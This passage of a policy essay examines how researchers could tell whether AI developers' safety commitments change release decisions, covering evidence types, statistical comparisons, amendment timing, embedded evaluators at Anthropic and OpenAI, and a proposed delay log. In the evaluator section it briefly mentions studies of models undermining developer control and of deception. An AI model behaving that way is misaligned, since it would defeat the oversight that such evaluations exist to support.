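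Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding any weakens the explanation only slightly. BetterEvaluation compares such evidence to finding a murder suspect with a recently fired gun. For a safety policy, it might be a message from before the decision in which a sales manager complains that the policy is blocking a launch. In an invented example, a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the policy constrained the decision. The researcher has a 20% chance of finding such a message if it did and a 1% chance if it didn't. Finding one would raise the estimate to 90%, while searching and finding nothing would lower it only to 26%.

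Of the other two kinds of evidence, one only makes an explanation more likely, as the late release itself does. The other confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, but evaluators rarely find it.

Rival explanations can both be true. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits Zaks with the point that when two causes can work independently, confirming one does not test the other. For example, proof that OpenAI's managers feared bad publicity in August 2026 would not rule out that the Preparedness Framework also affected Astra.

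A company's internal documents can mislead because people write them with readers in mind. A manager who wants a delay for commercial reasons may cite the safety policy because it sounds better, and staff who expect a lawsuit may stop writing down their doubts. If a rule works so well that nobody proposes breaking it, the documents may not mention it. A researcher therefore needs files from people who wanted to release the model as well as from those who didn't, and the company should not choose which files to hand over.

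### Comparing delays before and after a text changes

A researcher could also check whether a developer released models later than planned more often, or by a wider margin, after it adopted or strengthened a commitment. This requires the planned and actual dates of several releases before and after the change. Outsiders rarely know the planned dates. OpenAI, for example, had not announced a planned date for Astra.

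Companies often rewrite their policies after an incident, when they would have been more careful for a while anyway, so comparing their behavior before and after the rewrite can overstate the new policy's effect. The comparison can also miss an effect if the company started following the rule before adopting it. For more than a year before the October 2025 agreements, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already stop releases, so that period is a poor baseline for measuring what the agreements added.

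Comparing the developer with its rivals, as the study of net-zero banks did with non-members, helps to remove industry-wide trends. If competition cuts rivals' safety testing from ten weeks to six, while a developer with a new rule goes from ten weeks to eight, the rule may have added two weeks even though testing became shorter. This works only if the developer would have changed as its rivals did without the rule, which is hard to check with so few rivals.

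### Comparing developers with and without a clause

The small number of leading developers is an even bigger problem for a direct comparison. In another invented example, three of six developers have a clause that requires them to pause, and those three have the three longest delays. Even this result, the clearest possible in favour of the clause, would occur by chance one time in 20 if the clause had nothing to do with the delays, because there are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six.

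If the clause had no effect, the probability of a result at least this favourable would therefore be 0.05, which is the one-sided p-value. Many researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so even a perfect split only just qualifies. If one developer without the clause had waited slightly longer than the developer with it that waited least, the p-value would double to 0.10. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures of caution would have a 23% chance of finding a perfect split on at least one by luck.

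Adding more releases by the same six developers provides less evidence than their number suggests, because the same executives and investors influence all of a developer's decisions. The calculation also assumes that any three of the six were equally likely to have the clause. Cautious founders are more likely to adopt one, so the comparison would exaggerate its effect. The comparison could also understate the effect if developers without the clause wait because their rivals are waiting.

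A law can allow a better comparison if it covers some developers and not others for a fairly arbitrary reason. The penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers above a revenue limit, so in principle a researcher could compare those just above the limit with those just below it. But probably very few companies near the limit are training models large enough for the law to cover.

### Checking when amendments come

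A fair test of whether Anthropic amends its rules to escape them would count every amendment, including those made when no release was near. The company narrowed its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4, which could suggest that it does, but that amendment attracts attention because of its timing.

Some amendments will fall shortly before a release by chance. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and amends its policy four times a year. The two-week periods before its six releases cover 12 of the year's 52 weeks. If the amendments come at random times, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will fall in one of those periods.

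To reduce this problem, the researcher could ask people who don't know the dates to classify each amendment by whether it weakens the policy, strengthens it or does neither. If staff reread the policy before each release, all three kinds of amendment should cluster just before releases. If the company is amending the policy to avoid having to follow it, mainly the weakening amendments should cluster there.

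A company that weakens a rule just before it would restrict a new model may have an honest reason, because staff may discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. To identify such cases, a researcher would need to know which models were in development and whether the old wording would have restricted them. Repeated cases would suggest that the old rules had some force, since a company has no need to amend a rule it can ignore, but not enough to hold back the models.

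### Recording predictions before a threshold is reached

After a developer pauses, people easily convince themselves that the pause was obviously caused by its policy or was a publicity stunt. Writing down predictions beforehand makes this harder, but the predictions are useful only if people who think the written commitment matters expect something different from people who don't.

Anthropic's January 2027 decision on its delayed model is a good opportunity to test whether a commitment changes a decision. Suppose the framework on the pace of AI development due that month sets conditions for training. If Anthropic treats them as binding, we would expect training not to start until it reports meeting them. We would instead expect training to start soon after a rival releases a better model, whether or not Anthropic has met the conditions, if the decision depends on competition.

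Forecasts can help test whether a commitment changed a decision only if the commitment's conditions are precise and Anthropic reports honestly on whether it has met them. Forecasters should also predict whether the developer will decide that its model has reached a threshold. A correct forecast does not prove what caused the outcome, and nobody can score a forecast about what a company would have done without its policy. But over a few dozen decisions, researchers could compare forecasters who study the policies with those who look only at money and rivals. If the first group did no better, the policies would probably have little independent effect.

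### Which records exist?

Court evidence is valuable because witnesses testify under oath and judges can make companies hand over documents. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified about two requested delays but did not give their dates. Lawyers select evidence to win their case, so it may not fully explain a decision. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring out internal files about testing and monitoring, unless the parties settle first.

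Securities filings help show what a company knew and when. Anthropic is legally liable for misleading its investors, so its statement that it had met the threshold for automated research is more reliable than a similar claim in a blog post. But a company does not have to tell investors why it delayed each model, and its lawyers write the risk warnings to cover almost anything that might happen.

Reports required by law should become more useful over time. Ziosi presents SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for future policies, so that governments don't have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. But the incident reports are confidential, and developers don't have to list the models they held back in either those reports or the public risk summaries.

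Former employees can describe arguments that nobody wrote down. But many of them left because they were unhappy, and people who thought the policy was working had less reason to leave or to speak publicly. Former employees' accounts are more convincing when several people who left at different times and for different reasons describe the same event, or when someone says something that weakens their own side's case.

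### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators have been a new possible source of evidence since late 2026. They are outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. Before then, outsiders mostly tested finished models. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught it. Tests of finished models also reveal little about how a company decides whether to train or release a model.

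Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted Amodei's September pledge to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify, among other things, whether Anthropic keeps its commitments. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about building and deploying models and speak directly to employees, which is the access a researcher would need to trace a decision.

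Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up, were the first independent researchers to get employee-level access at Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

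These rights are stronger than before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but that review relied only on its internal risk report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

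METR also saw a company's public and private statements differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the company's research speed-up at less than a factor of two, but that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A researcher who wanted to know whether Anthropic thought a rule was about to apply would learn much more from the private version.

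Legal privilege could be a serious obstacle. If Anthropic's lawyers wrote a memo on whether the policy required a delay, it might be the most informative document, but Anthropic could redact it.

A month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Gyges argued that METR was too small, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Lack of authority matters less for detecting a commitment's effect than for stopping a release, because a researcher looking for an effect only needs to see the evidence and report it. Personal ties matter more, since judging why a company acted depends on whose explanation the evaluator believes. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman,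 Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A finding about motives is especially hard for a second team to repeat.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, and in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) named four organisations. The new terms give them more freedom to publish, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

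The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.
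- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

None of the organisations has the task of finding out why OpenAI releases or delays a model, and the rules would make that difficult. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A researcher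 would be most likely to find evidence of a manager complaining about a rule in those messages.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Those findings could help the committee decide when to use its veto, even if the public never sees the evidence.

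### What developers could disclose

A few modest disclosures would make the effects of a commitment much easier to see:

- A log of every release or training run that the developer delayed, restricted or cancelled, with the planned and actual dates and the rule it applied. It should include cases in which safety staff asked for a delay and managers refused.
- The planned date of each release, which the developer would give to an outside evaluator before the final safety tests began.
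- A note with every amendment to the policy, explaining whether the old wording would have restricted any model in development.
- A yearly figure for the computing power used for safety research, with the same definition each year.

For example, a developer might record in a log that it planned to release a model on 3 March but released it on 24 March because section 4 of its policy required a classifier that was not ready. One entry would prove little, but after two or three years of entries, researchers could compare delays before and after a rule changed and ask evaluators to check the most important cases against internal files.

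Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra was writing mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same problem affects claims about why a company delayed a model. A log with dates and section numbers would at least give evaluators something definite to check.

A company could keep a log and still protect the information that developers will say they need to keep secret. Planned dates could help rivals, and details of a failed test could help attackers. In the risk assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. The log would not need to contain test results or training methods, and the company could publish each entry six months late, when most of the models would already be public or out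 of date. For a model used only internally, even a late entry could reveal something sensitive, so an evaluator could keep the full log and publish only the number of delays.

Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra pointed out that competitors learn about one another's safety work mostly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

Legal risk is a better reason to object. A log showing when a company knew a model was dangerous would help anyone suing the company, so a careful developer that published one voluntarily could end up worse off than a rival that kept no records. If California required the log from every large developer, the careful ones would not be the only ones facing that risk.

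Developers could also manipulate the log. A company might set unrealistically early dates so that ordinary delays looked like caution, or cite safety as the reason for a delay caused by a bad training run. An evaluator could check the planned dates against advertising bookings, promises to customers and reservations of computing power, which are expensive to fake. It is harder to stop a company from recording dozens of trivial delays to impress regulators. The log should therefore record the length of each delay, and researchers should give the most weight to long delays that the company's sales staff opposed.
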